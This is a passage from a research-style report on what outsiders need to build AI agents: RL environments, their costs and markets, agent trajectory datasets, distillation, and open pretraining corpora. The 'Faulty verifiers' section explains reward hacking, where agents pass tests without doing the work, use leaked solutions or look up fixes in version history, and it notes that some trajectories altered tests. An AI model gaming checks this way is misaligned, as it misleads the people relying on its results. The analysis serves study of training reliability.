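Another way to avoid wasted attempts is to write tasks of the right difficulty. With a pass-or-fail reward, the variance among attempts is p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of success. It peaks at 0.25 when p is one half and falls to 0.09 when p is 0.9. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Envs-FORGE*, therefore measured how often the learner solved an existing task, then chose how to rewrite it. They assumed that a harder version of the same task lowers the success rate by 0.25, that an easier version raises it by 0.25,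 and that a change of setting leaves it alone. (Moving to a neighbouring skill shrinks these shifts by about a third.) They scored each option by

exp(−(p̃ − 0.5)² / (2 × 0.2²)),

where p̃ is the predicted success rate. If the learner already solves a task 80% of the time, a harder version has a predicted rate of 0.55 and scores 0.97, a change of setting scores 0.32, and an easier version scores 0.04. The program picks the harder version, and a language model rewrites the instructions, files, solution, tests and container together. The team made 100 environments this way, using about 28,800 tokens for each, and trained a 35-billion-parameter model on two GPUs.

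Wang and colleagues imitated everyday applications such as shops, banks and travel sites. Starting from 100 popular domain names, GPT-5 proposed 1,000 applications and ten tasks for each. For each application, it then designed a database to support the tasks, filled it with sample records, and wrote about 35 tools for reading and changing them. When the code crashed, the pipeline sent the error message back to GPT-5 to try again. This cost $57.09 per 100 environments, or about $570 for the whole set. An open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B, could also do this, but its environment code ran in 77% of cases, compared with 87% for GPT-5, and had more bugs.

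Training in these environments improved every model in the table, by very different amounts.

| Training material | Starting model | Test | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liang and colleagues: about 3,700 recorded attempts at mined repair tasks | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | SWE-bench Verified | 4.0% | 30.0% |
| Shen and colleagues: 560 command-line tasks | Qwen3-8B | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 3.1% | 10.7% |
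| Wu and colleagues: 100 command-line tasks | Qwen 3.5 35B | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 23.0% | 29.4% |
| Wang and colleagues: 3,315 tasks in 526 imitation applications | Qwen3-8B | BFCLv3, a test of tool use | 53.8 | 65.9 |

The 560 SETA tasks brought the 8-billion-parameter model close to Nvidia's Nemotron-Terminal model of the same size, which scored 13.0% after imitating more than 254,000 recorded attempts. They helped a stronger model less, raising DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 40% to 43%, barely more than the margin of error. In the Envs-FORGE experiment, simpler ways of writing 100 tasks raised the Terminal-Bench score to between 24.1% and 27.3%. Matching the difficulty to the model being trained thus added about two points, or two tasks out of 89.

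Training on Agent World Model also helped most with easy tasks. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 26.7 points on the BFCLv3 tasks that needed the fewest tool calls and 1.1 points on those that needed the most. Wang and colleagues conclude that success on hard tasks depends on what the starting model can already do. If that holds for other environments, outsiders will get the most from them when they also have a strong open-weight model.

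Variety seems to matter too. Training the 4-billion-parameter version on ten of the environments made it worse, but training it on 100 produced large gains, and the gains were larger still with 526. A collection that many people contribute to could supply that variety.

### Shared and private supplies

The best-known shared collection is the Environments Hub, run by the start-up behind INTELLECT-3. In June 2026, Prime Intellect (2026) counted more than 2,500 environments from over 400 contributors, covering subjects including software engineering, web browsing, science, data analysis, robot simulation and cybersecurity. The count is weak evidence of quality. It also can't be compared directly with the 32,079 tasks from Nebius, because one environment can hold a single task or hundreds.

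Prime Intellect announced these figures as it joined Nvidia's Nemotron coalition, a group of companies that develops open models together. Other members include Mistral AI, Perplexity, Cursor and Thinking Machines Lab. Prime Intellect promised to release its contributions alongside new Nemotron models, under licences that allow free reuse. Outsiders would then get the weights and matching practice tasks together, and Prime Intellect would sell the computing service to train on them.

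The leading laboratories buy much of their supply of environments privately. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly gave prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, and contracts often ran to six or seven figures a quarter. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as shared ones. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reported that copies of websites often cost about $20,000 each and that OpenAI had bought hundreds, which it can reuse for later models. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000.

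Estimates of total spending vary widely. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* put Anthropic's actual spending at tens of millions of dollars a year and expected it to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Wing VC has a financial interest in the market because it helped fund Bespoke Labs, an environment maker that raised $40 million (Dina 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Other investors have also funded environment makers. Palazzolo, in *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data*, reported a $750 million valuation for Fleet, which sells copies of popular applications. A newer company, Plato, raised $16 million in October 2026 to simulate whole jobs (Stanciuc 2026, *Plato raises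 $16M to build fake offices*).

Laboratories would be unlikely to pay these prices if a 57-cent imitation application did the same job. They pay for realistic business software, tasks from people who know the work, and checking. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees named quality control as the main obstacle to growth, and a laboratory researcher complained that many copied websites were too buggy to be useful. The public supply is strongest in programming and command-line work, where much of the checking can be done with existing code and tests.

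### Faulty verifiers

Even there, many tasks have faults, as the Tmax team found when it inspected its own. Some tests reject correct work. In one SETA task, the agent had to archive a set of projects and write a report counting the successes and failures. The instructions didn't specify names for the entries, but the tests accepted only particular ones, such as "archived_successfully". GPT-5.4 failed the same two tests in all five attempts. The reference solution had passed because the model that wrote it also wrote the tests and used the same names in both. Shen and colleagues had a separate model examine the tasks that no attempt had solved, and it found 94 with faults of this sort, about 2% of those it audited.

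If every attempt fails such a test, the developer has wasted the computing time, but if one happens to guess the right name, training rewards the guess.

Tests can also pass when the agent hasn't done the work. The five tests that Shen and colleagues print for the Java task check only the finished report, so an agent could pass them all by counting the ten events itself and typing the totals, without repairing the program. Some tasks also leak their solutions. Badertdinov and colleagues checked 509 model-written bug descriptions and found that 23% revealed some detail of the fix, though only 2.4% gave the full solution. In a carelessly prepared repository, the agent may also be able to look up later versions of the code, which contain the fix.

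When a model exploits such gaps, developers call it reward hacking, and GRPO can strongly reinforce it. If seven legitimate attempts at a hard task fail and an eighth passes by a trick, the eighth gets a large advantage, +2.65, because it is the only success, and the trick becomes more likely in later attempts.

Wang and colleagues trained the same models in the same environments with three different verifiers to measure how much the choice matters. The first was a language model that judged the record of the attempt. The second was a program that compared the database before and after the attempt. The third was a language model given both the record and the program's findings. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 54.9 on BFCLv3 before training. Its score fell to 51.9 with the language model alone, and rose to 55.7 with the program and 64.5 with the two combined. The 14-billion-parameter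 model improved with all three, but gained about twice as much with the combined verifier as with either of the others.

Even the combined version made the 8-billion-parameter model worse at recognising when no available tool fitted the request. Its score on that part of the test fell from 76.4 to 70.8. Wang and colleagues had also penalised any step that wasn't a correctly formatted tool call, and the score probably fell because training had never rewarded the model for declining.

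Published methods can make up for some of these faults. Badertdinov and colleagues label tasks whose tests or descriptions look unreliable, so that others can leave them out. In *EnvSched*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) replay suspicious actions that earned a reward and drop the affected tasks. Their program also predicts which remaining tasks will give mixed results, and spreads each batch across many environments. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on an existing public set of 51 environments did better after 40 updates on the chosen tasks than at any point in 120 updates on random ones. Better methods can therefore make existing public environments more useful.

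### The raw material

A ban on publishing agent environments would be hard to enforce because they are built from material that ordinary software development makes public. Programmers write tests to keep their projects working, maintainers keep old versions to trace mistakes, and forum users post answers to help one another. Even if a regulator removed every finished dataset, an outsider with an open-weight model could turn this material into tasks again for a few thousand dollars. To prevent this, the regulator would have to restrict open-source development.

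Restrictions could more easily cover environments that depend on something scarce, such as a close copy of a commercial product or tasks from experienced bankers and lawyers. But most of those are already private because their makers sell them.

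## Released reasoning traces and agent trajectories

An environment helps only a builder who can run it thousands of times with a model that sometimes succeeds. A recording of another model's finished attempt is easier to use, because a smaller model can learn from the text alone, without a sandbox or a verifier. Companies and research groups now publish hundreds of thousands of these recordings.

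### Learning from a teacher's text

Training on such recordings is a form of distillation. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that a developer can target particular skills by choosing what to ask the teacher model and how often. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, and some, including OpenAI, offer customers tools for distillation.

The student learns to predict the teacher's tokens in the same way that a base model learns to predict ordinary text. In an agent's trajectory, though, the computer wrote part of the record. The student has to read those replies but shouldn't learn to produce them, so the training program masks them, which means it leaves them out of the loss:

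L = −Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) / Σₜ mₜ

Here xₜ is the token at position t and p is the student's probability for it. The mask mₜ is 1 if the teacher wrote the token and 0 if it came from the task description or the computer.

Suppose a function that averages a list of numbers crashes when the list is empty, and a teacher repairs it in three steps.

| Step | Teacher's text (m = 1) | Computer's reply (m = 0) |
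| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Decides to reproduce the fault and runs the tests (40 tokens) | An error report that ends with a division by zero on line 12 (300 tokens) |
| 2 | Works out that an empty list has length zero and edits line 12 (90 tokens) | A confirmation of the edit (10 tokens) |
| 3 | Runs the tests again (20 tokens) | A list of eight passing tests (50 tokens) |

Only 150 of these 510 tokens count towards the loss. Without the mask, 70% of the tokens would train the student to predict error reports and test results, and an agent trained this way might make up a test result instead of waiting for the real one.

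The 150 tokens don't all add the same amount to the sum. Most programs for fixing bugs begin by running the tests, so the student may already give a token in step 1 a probability of 0.9, which adds −ln 0.9, or about 0.1. If it gives a probability of only 0.05 to the token that begins the right edit in step 2, that token adds about 3.0. Training therefore changes the student most where it would have acted differently from the teacher.

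A builder who has the teacher's weights can also train a model to match the probability the teacher gave to every possible token. Published text is less informative because it shows only the tokens the teacher chose.

### Imitation compared with practice

When all of a model's attempts at a task fail, it learns nothing from reinforcement learning, but imitation still provides a training target for every token the teacher wrote.

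*Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, using average scores across three tests of programming and command-line work.

| Training | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2.7% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 3.6% |
| Imitation of 10,000 trajectories | 15.9% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 21.7% |

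Imitation was also cheaper. Fine-tuning the model on 10,000 trajectories took 160 GPU-hours, or $320 at an assumed $2 per hour, while the team's main reinforcement learning run took about 1,100 GPU-hours on older chips (24 GPUs for about 46 hours). The imitation figure excludes the cost of running the teacher, which users of a published dataset avoid.

Reinforcement learning from a weak start worked better than this in the SETA experiment, which also used Qwen3-8B. SETA gave partial credit, whereas Raoof and colleagues rewarded only complete success. The tasks also differed, so the two results don't show how much the partial credit helped.

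A weakness of imitation is that the student trains on situations the teacher encountered, not those it encounters itself. Once it makes a mistake the teacher never made, the rest of the recording is little help. If a student chose as well as its teacher at 98% of steps and could never recover from a bad choice, it would complete a 60-step task without a bad choice only about 30% of the time. Real agents recover from some mistakes, but they need practice or examples of recovery to learn how.

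That may be why reinforcement learning after imitation helped so much. The model in the last row scored 15.1% after imitating its teacher, and reinforcement learning added 6.6 points. According to Raoof and colleagues, the model stopped cycling through searches and reasoning and settled into a short routine of exploring the code, changing it and submitting the result. Across a wider set of seven tests, imitating 10,000 trajectories and then doing reinforcement learning on 5,000 tasks gave an average of 27.9%, about the same as the 27.4% from imitating 100,000 trajectories. An outsider with plenty of trajectories can therefore skip much of the reinforcement learning, and one with good environments needs fewer trajectories, though a model this weak seems to need some to start with.

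### How Nvidia built Open-SWE-Traces

In June 2026 Nvidia released one of the largest public collections of agent trajectories, with 207,489 attempts to fix bugs in real software. *OPEN-SWE-TRACES* (Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026) took its tasks from SWE-rebench V2, the Nebius collection of mined pull requests. It kept only pull requests in nine programming languages, from projects whose licences allow the code to be freely redistributed, which left about 20,000.

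Two open-weight models served as teachers. MiniMax-M2.5 wrote out its reasoning as it worked, and Qwen3.5-122B did not. Each ran in two free harnesses, OpenHands and SWE-agent, which give an agent different tools and format the results differently.

Ahmad and colleagues then discarded attempts that crashed, changed nothing, altered the tests instead of the program, or repeatedly misused the tools. They also dropped any attempt that reached the step limit, even if it had fixed the bug. Finally, to catch agents that had looked for the answer in the project's version history, they automatically checked every command and removed trajectories containing any that could have revealed the fix.

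Ahmad and colleagues kept trajectories that simply failed to fix the bug alongside the 65,244 that succeeded. Student models trained on the whole collection scored 57.1% on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 repair tasks in several languages, while those trained only on the successes scored 49.6%. The team suggests that failed attempts show a student how to handle difficult situations. But the whole collection is also much bigger, so some of the gain could come from the extra text. A comparison between equal numbers of trajectories would have tested this.

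Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript account for 161,270 trajectories, while C and C++ together have 985. This uneven coverage probably matters, because adding the other eight languages to the Python trajectories raised the Multilingual score from 43.1% to 57.1%. Here too, the collection grew at the same time, so the extra data may explain some of the gain.

In OpenHands, the teacher that reasoned averaged 58 steps, compared with 94 for the one that didn't. Ahmad and colleagues attribute the difference to the reasoning, though the two teachers are different models, so it may have other causes. Students also picked up habits that suited one harness. Moving a student to the harness it hadn't trained in lowered its score by 0.7 to 4.6 points. The team warns that students probably also inherit their teachers' errors.

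The team's reported averages imply that the teachers wrote roughly 5 billion tokens across the published trajectories. Generating them again would cost about $10,000 at an assumed $2 per million tokens. The teachers would also have to reread the growing record at every step, which would add to that cost, possibly several times over. Both teachers, both harnesses and the tasks are public, so a funded group could remake the collection, and for now the release mostly saves such a group money and some weeks of work. A small group gains more, because it can fine-tune a 30-billion-parameter model of the kind that reached 61.7% on SWE-bench Verified, without running a 122-billion-parameter teacher.

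### Which trajectories are worth copying

Raoof and colleagues belong to the OpenThoughts-Agent project, a collaboration between Berkeley, Stanford and more than twenty other institutions. They set out to learn which choices make a collection useful, because developers rarely publish this information. They point out that DeepSeek's report on its V4 model has two paragraphs on training data in more than 50 pages.

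They ran over 100 controlled experiments, usually changing one choice at a time. In a standard experiment, they generated 10,000 trajectories, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on them, and evaluated the resulting model on the same three tests as before. The usual teacher was GLM-4.7, an open-weight model from Z.ai.

The source of the tasks mattered most. Across 95 ways of obtaining tasks, the students' scores ranged from 0% to 32.3% on a 100-task sample of SWE-bench Verified, and from 0.4% to 10.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. SWE-smith, the older set of repair tasks, gave the best results on the SWE-bench sample, and questions from SuperUser, a help forum for computer users, gave the best results on Terminal-Bench. A forum about the cryptocurrency Tezos, which a list of sensitive training material would probably leave out, came third overall.

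GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest of the five teacher models, but its students did worst, averaging 11.9% compared with 18.2% for students of GLM-4.7, a downloadable model. One possible reason is that OpenAI doesn't show its models' full reasoning, so the students may have seen the teacher's commands but little of the reasoning behind them. Another is that a very capable teacher may finish too quickly, since longer attempts made better training examples even when the total amount of text was the same.

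Mixing data sources helped only up to a point. With 10,000 examples, a mixture of the four best sources did better overall than the best source alone, which produced a student model that was good at software repair but poor at the command line. With 100,000 examples, eight sources did not clearly outperform four, and sixteen did worse on all three tests.

The number of distinct tasks was a tighter limit. Recording more attempts at the same tasks stopped helping after about 32,000 examples. The Tezos forum had supplied only 997 questions, so the team had a language model rewrite them into more than 21,000 versions. The student models' scores began to rise again, even though the new versions contained no new underlying problems. At the smaller scale, similar rewriting had made no reliable difference.

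The final collection has 100,000 examples. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to imitate them averaged 44.8% on seven agent benchmarks, up from 22.8% before training. The best earlier model with open data, Nvidia's Nemotron-Terminal-32B, started from the same model and averaged 40.9% after training on 264,000 examples.

The lead comes mainly from a few of the tests. The OpenThoughts model was 12 points ahead on SWE-bench Verified and 17 on a test of tool use, but only one point ahead on Terminal-Bench 2.0. It was 15 points behind on a test that uses medical records.

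All the models in that comparison started from Qwen3, which newer open-weight models have overtaken. The 9-billion-parameter Tmax model, which started from Qwen 3.5, scores higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 than the much larger OpenThoughts model, which scored 26.2%. Raoof and colleagues left studying the effect of their data on Qwen 3.5 to later work.

The project's findings may stay useful longer than its trajectories. If each experiment took the 160 GPU-hours of a standard run, 100 experiments would take 16,000 GPU-hours, or about $32,000 at $2 an hour, before the cost of running teachers and sandboxes. Other builders can now use the sources that worked without repeating the experiments. The project has also released its training sets, code, experimental data and models.

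### Covert harvesting from closed models

Nvidia and the OpenThoughts team both trained student models on the outputs of models that anyone may download, and published the results under their own names. Some developers instead secretly collect the outputs of closed models, in violation of the owners' terms. The resulting text can look much the same, but a closed model's owner can detect the collection and try to stop it.

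In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling its Claude models. The company said they had generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek, and said the campaigns focused on reasoning, coding and tool use. These are one company's claims about its competitors, and they rest largely on its own account records.

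Open-SWE-Traces contains roughly 18 million model turns, which is more than all three campaigns combined if one exchange is about one turn, so the campaigns' volume is less remarkable than it sounds. The advantage of using Claude would have been a stronger teacher model and the freedom to query it on exactly the skills the laboratories' own models lacked.

How much these laboratories gained is disputed. Anthropic holds that their rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. *The distillation panic*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, explains why that share is hard to measure. Developers use other models throughout post-training to write answers, compare them and check results, as well as to transfer specific skills. After several rounds, nobody can easily say what one teacher model contributed.

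Public collections may pass on skills that were themselves copied from another model. MiniMax made one of Nvidia's two teacher models. If Anthropic's account is right and the harvested material went into that model, some of Claude's skill has indirectly reached a freely licensed dataset. Anthropic did not name the MiniMax model that benefited, so this is only a possibility. A builder who downloads the dataset has no practical way to check.

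In October 2026 Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that "early evidence" suggested the company's new methods had cut the amount of data harvested in such campaigns by around 90 to 99%. The figure counts only reasoning tokens, according to a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). It does not measure how many final answers and commands the same laboratories still collect.

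### Exact traces and summaries

Companies guard their models' reasoning most closely because it is especially useful for training. Several now show customers only a summary of the reasoning, or nothing at all, which also leaves safety researchers with less to examine. A summary may include the conclusion that a bug was on line 12 but omit the two wrong guesses that came first and the observation that ruled them out. A student model trained on that summary learns to produce the conclusion without most of the steps that would let it reach a similar conclusion elsewhere.

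Anthropic has measured how much more a student model gains from full reasoning traces than from summaries. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, 许's article on the October announcement for a Chinese financial news site, reports that a student trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified. With summaries it scored 71.8%. The gap of 8.6 points is 43 bugs out of 500. But 71.8% is still well above what the OpenThoughts and Nvidia students reached, so summaries are still useful to a builder with a good starting model.

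OpenAI reported a similar result the following month in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that students trained on exact traces for coding and defensive security did better than students trained on high-level summaries. The advantage remained after a small amount of reinforcement learning. Both companies sell access to the models they are protecting, so they have a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to keep traces private. But their findings fit those of researchers with no such interest, who found that GPT-5.3-Codex performed poorly as a teacher.

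*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that some defences weaken once a builder trains the student model further, so protection that looks good in a first test may not last.

Closed laboratories now withhold their models' full reasoning traces, but this is hardly a problem with open-weight teachers. Anyone who runs MiniMax-M2.5 on their own machines can see every token it writes, and Nvidia deliberately kept the model's reasoning in the dataset. Full traces are therefore available in quantity from models some months behind the closed ones.

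### When the teacher is gone

The owner of a closed model can ban accounts, change what its service returns, or retire the model, but it has no control over text that other people have already saved. Even if DeepSeek withdrew R1 and every copy of the weights disappeared, developers could still use the R1 traces that Hugging Face published to train a student model to reason in the same way. That model could then generate training examples for other models.

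Datasets are also easier to store than models. At about four characters per token, the text written by the teacher models in Open-SWE-Traces would take up some 20 gigabytes, and the computers' output would add more. An ordinary laptop can hold a copy of the text until somebody has a use for it. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up around 240 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each, and running them requires several expensive chips.

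A dataset preserves only part of what its teacher model could do, and builders can't query it with new questions. A builder who wants a C++ agent has only 302 C++ trajectories to use from Nvidia's collection, however good the teachers were at C++. A dataset also becomes less useful as starting models improve. The Tmax team found that training Qwen 3.5 9B on mostly older Nvidia trajectories made it worse.

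Old trajectories lose value only as long as better starting models keep becoming available. If a tool-only regime cut off that supply, the old trajectories would remain useful.

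## Open pretraining corpora and models trained from scratch

Outsiders who can't download a good starting model can train one themselves on public text. This is the only way to build an agent without starting from somebody else's weights. A few groups have made it much easier by releasing fully open models, which come with the pretraining data, code and recipe needed to retrain them from scratch.

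Most developers disclose far less. *What Carries Forward* (2026) examined what developers said about pretraining in 41 model releases. All 14 releases that it classed as open-source or reproducible included enough information for others to replicate the training data. None of the 27 open-weight releases did, though 23 included the amount of data used.

### From web crawl to corpus

*Dolma* (2024) describes an early open corpus from Ai2, with three trillion tokens of web pages, papers, code, books and social media. Its successor, Dolma 3, has about 5.9 trillion. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ai2 made Dolma 3 and trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on it. Web pages account for 76% of Dolma 3's tokens, scientific PDFs for 14% and code for 7%, and most of the rest is mathematics.

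The web pages come from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly copies much of the public web and lets anyone download the copies. Ai2 extracted the readable text from 104 of these copies, the latest from December 2024. Most of the remaining work was removing parts of that text.

| Step | What it removes | Documents left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text extraction | Page code | 252.6 billion |
| Simple filters | Spam, adult sites, very short or repetitive pages, languages other than English | 38.8 billion |
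| Exact deduplication | Identical copies | 12.8 billion |
| Near-duplicate removal | Pages that differ only in details such as headers | 9.8 billion |
| Repeated-passage removal | Boilerplate within documents, 14% of the text | 9.7 billion |

The near-duplicate step computes a short fingerprint for each page and compares only pages whose fingerprints partly match, because comparing every pair among billions of pages would take too long.

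Ai2 then used small classifiers to sort the surviving pages into 24 topics and score their quality. To decide how much of each topic to include, the team trained many tiny models (30 million parameters each) on different mixtures and used the results to predict the best mixture, which favoured science and software. Within a topic, the team dropped the worst pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times.

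Ai2 has released the finished mixture, the larger pool behind it and the processing code. The mixture is roughly 27 terabytes and fits on a few hard drives. Builders can also use Hugging Face's FineWeb, which has about 15 trillion tokens from the same crawl. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC has about 6.3 trillion tokens, nearly a third of which language models generated by rephrasing web pages or turning them into questions and answers. The Common Pile, at 8 terabytes, contains only public-domain and openly licensed text. Because these collections overlap, outsiders would lose little if any one of them disappeared.

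### What pretraining costs

A standard formula estimates the computing needed to train a model:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to change the weights. The formula leaves out some smaller computations, such as relating the tokens in a long text to one another.

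Training a model with 32 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens takes 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10¹²), or about 1.15 × 10²⁴ operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can theoretically perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a good training run achieves around 40% of that. The run would therefore take about 800,000 chip-hours and would cost $1.6 million at $2 per chip-hour.

Olmo 3 32B is almost exactly this size, so Ai2's figures can be used to check the formula. The team pretrained it on 5.5 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives about 733,000 GPU-hours. The run took 9.5 days on 512 H100s and 35 days on 1,024, or about 977,000 GPU-hours. At the speed Ettinger and colleagues report, an uninterrupted run would have taken about 780,000, so crashes and other delays probably account for most of the difference.

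Going from the start of pretraining to a finished reasoning model took 56 days on a 1,024-chip cluster. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million, about 1.7 times the formula's estimate. Their figure includes nine days of post-training but not salaries or the experiments on smaller models that produced the recipe. It is less than half of Cottier's estimate for OPT-175B, a much weaker model.

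Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 4.4 million chip-hours, at a cost of about $8.8 million. With the same overhead as Olmo 3, the total cost would be around $15 million.

Mixture-of-experts models cost less to train for their size because they use only some of their parameters on each token, and N includes only those. DeepSeek-V3, the model behind R1, uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives a cost of $4.6 million, and DeepSeek reported $5.6 million. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller model from the chipmaker AMD, which uses 2.8 billion of its 16 billion parameters per token and trained on 7.1 trillion tokens. AMD used its own chips, but the same computation on H100s would cost about $170,000.

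A medium-sized company or a university with access to a public supercomputer can afford these sums, but a handful of volunteers usually can't. Computing power is still the main barrier to training from scratch, so limits on it could partly substitute for keeping methods secret.

### The fully open models

Ettinger and colleagues tested several fully open base models alongside open-weight ones. The scores below are averages over several mathematics and programming tests.

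| Base model | Developer | Training tokens | Operations (6ND) | Mathematics | Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3 32B | Ai2 | about 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Marin 32B | Stanford-led project | 6.5 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 49.3 | 30.8 |
| Apertus 70B | Swiss universities and supercomputing centre | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 39.7 | 23.3 |
| K2-V2 70B | LLM360 | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 72.9 | 38.4 |
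| Olmo 3 7B | Ai2 | about 6 trillion | 2.5 × 10²³ | 54.7 | 30.7 |
| Qwen 3 8B (open-weight) | Alibaba | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 67.2 | 46.1 |

K2-V2 and Apertus 70B have the same number of parameters and were trained on the same number of tokens, yet K2-V2 scores 33 points higher in mathematics. The projects had different aims. Apertus covers more than 1,000 languages, and its developers left out sites whose owners had opted out of crawling, even where older copies were available. Still, the comparison shows how much performance depends on the choice of data. A fully open release discloses that choice, and a cap on computing power doesn't restrict it.

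Computing power matters too. Alibaba used nearly seven times as much for Qwen 3 8B as Ai2 did for Olmo 3 7B, according to *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), and Qwen's code score is about 50% higher. Ai2 also chose its data partly based on results from these tests, which may inflate its models' scores. On LBPP, a programming test that Ai2 did not use until the end, Olmo 3 32B scored 21.8, against 40.3 for Alibaba's older Qwen 2.5 32B.

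Several fully open models have appeared in 2026. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe an October update for which they trained the 70-billion-parameter Apertus on another 2 trillion tokens and the 8-billion version on another 4 trillion. The models can now interpret images and audio, reason before answering and use tools more reliably. The team has published its intermediate weights and code, and all the training datasets are available for download. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models "still trail their open-weight peers in capabilities".

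Instella-MoE was released under a similar policy, with weights from every major training stage. After post-training, it averaged 73.2 across tests of instructions, reasoning, mathematics, coding and chat, compared with 72.0 for Olmo 3 7B and 69.7 for the open-weight Qwen3.5-4B. Soofi S, a German–English model released in July, came with an exact count of the tokens from each source (*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, 2026). All of these models are small or medium-sized, but the fully open groups may soon attempt larger ones, since Ai2 released training software for large mixture-of-experts models in October.

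Results on agent tests are more mixed. Ai2 tested the version of Olmo 3 that answers without long reasoning on function calling (choosing the right software tool and filling in its settings), web search and questions about scientific papers.

| Test | Olmo 3.1 32B | Qwen 2.5 32B | Qwen 3 32B, reasoning off | Qwen 3 VL 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BFCLv3, function calling | 58.8 | 62.8 | 63.1 | 66.3 |
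| SimpleQA, with web search | 84.7 | 90.0 | 86.7 | 91.5 |
| LitQA2, with a paper database | 55.6 | 26.2 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

On the first two tests, Olmo 3.1 (December 2025) scored below even Qwen 2.5 (September 2024). On LitQA2 it beat Qwen 3 by only about seven of 75 questions, and the lead is less impressive because Ai2 had trained Olmo on recordings of an agent using the same paper database.

None of these tests resembles an hour of work on a software project. For agents that do such work, even Ai2 started from Alibaba's models, building Tmax on Qwen 3.5 and its SERA coding agents on Qwen 3. SERA solves more than 55% of SWE-bench Verified, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ai2 launches family of open-source AI developer agents* (2026). Since the most committed fully open developer chose Qwen for these agents, other outsiders will probably do the same while Qwen is available.

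Fully open models contribute more where companies withhold parts of their releases. Alibaba never released the base version of Qwen 3 32B, and Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a post by one of Olmo's developers, notes that some popular model sizes had not had a new leading base model since Qwen 2.5. The Olmo 3 models filled that gap for builders who want to change a model before post-training, and for safety researchers who need to trace behaviour to training data.

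### Agent skills in mid-training

Olmo 3's short mid-training stage raised the 32-billion-parameter model's mathematics score from 48.4 to 69.7 and its code score from 29.8 to 39.7. The stage consisted of two runs of 100 billion tokens each, whose weights the team averaged. To choose the mathematics data alone, the team compared 25 sources in 80 trial runs, typically of 10 billion tokens each. If each trial used a 7-billion-parameter model, the formula gives a total cost of about $47,000, an expense that anyone who reads the results can avoid.

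Other groups have designed mid-training data specifically for agents. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) starts from the same raw material as many repair environments, GitHub pull requests, but doesn't need to install or run the software. For each pull request, the team assembled a single document containing:

1. the bug report, if there was one
2. the full text of the files that the programmer later changed, as they stood beforehand
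3. a summary of the change, written by a Qwen model
4. the edits themselves, in order, each with a short explanation

Ordinary code corpora show only finished files. A model trained to predict a document that shows a pull request's relevant files and then its changes practises reading files before changing them, much as an agent does. The code doesn't have to run, so far more pull requests can be used this way than can be turned into training environments. The team kept about 10 million pull requests, with some overlap, which yielded 68.6 billion tokens. It estimates that GitHub has around 300 million pull requests.

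These documents never show a test failing or a command returning an error. The team therefore added 74,000 recordings of GLM-4.6, an open-weight model, working on real repair tasks, including many failed attempts. The table gives the resulting scores on SWE-bench Verified for two sizes of Qwen 2.5 base model.

| Mid-training | Fine-tuning | 32B | 72B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Older public trajectories (SWE-smith) | 34.8% | 38.0% |
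| Pull requests | Older public trajectories (SWE-smith) | 39.5% | 46.4% |
| None | Successful GLM-4.6 recordings | 53.0% | 56.6% |
| Pull requests | Successful GLM-4.6 recordings | 54.1% | 58.2% |
| Pull requests and recordings | Successful GLM-4.6 recordings | 56.1% | 58.5% |
| Python pull requests and recordings | None | 49.9% | 54.8% |

Mid-training added only two or three points when the trajectories were good, but more than eight points to the larger model when they were poor. Training the 72-billion-parameter model on the whole collection would take about 22,000 H100-hours, or $44,000, not counting the cost of running Qwen and GLM to produce the text.

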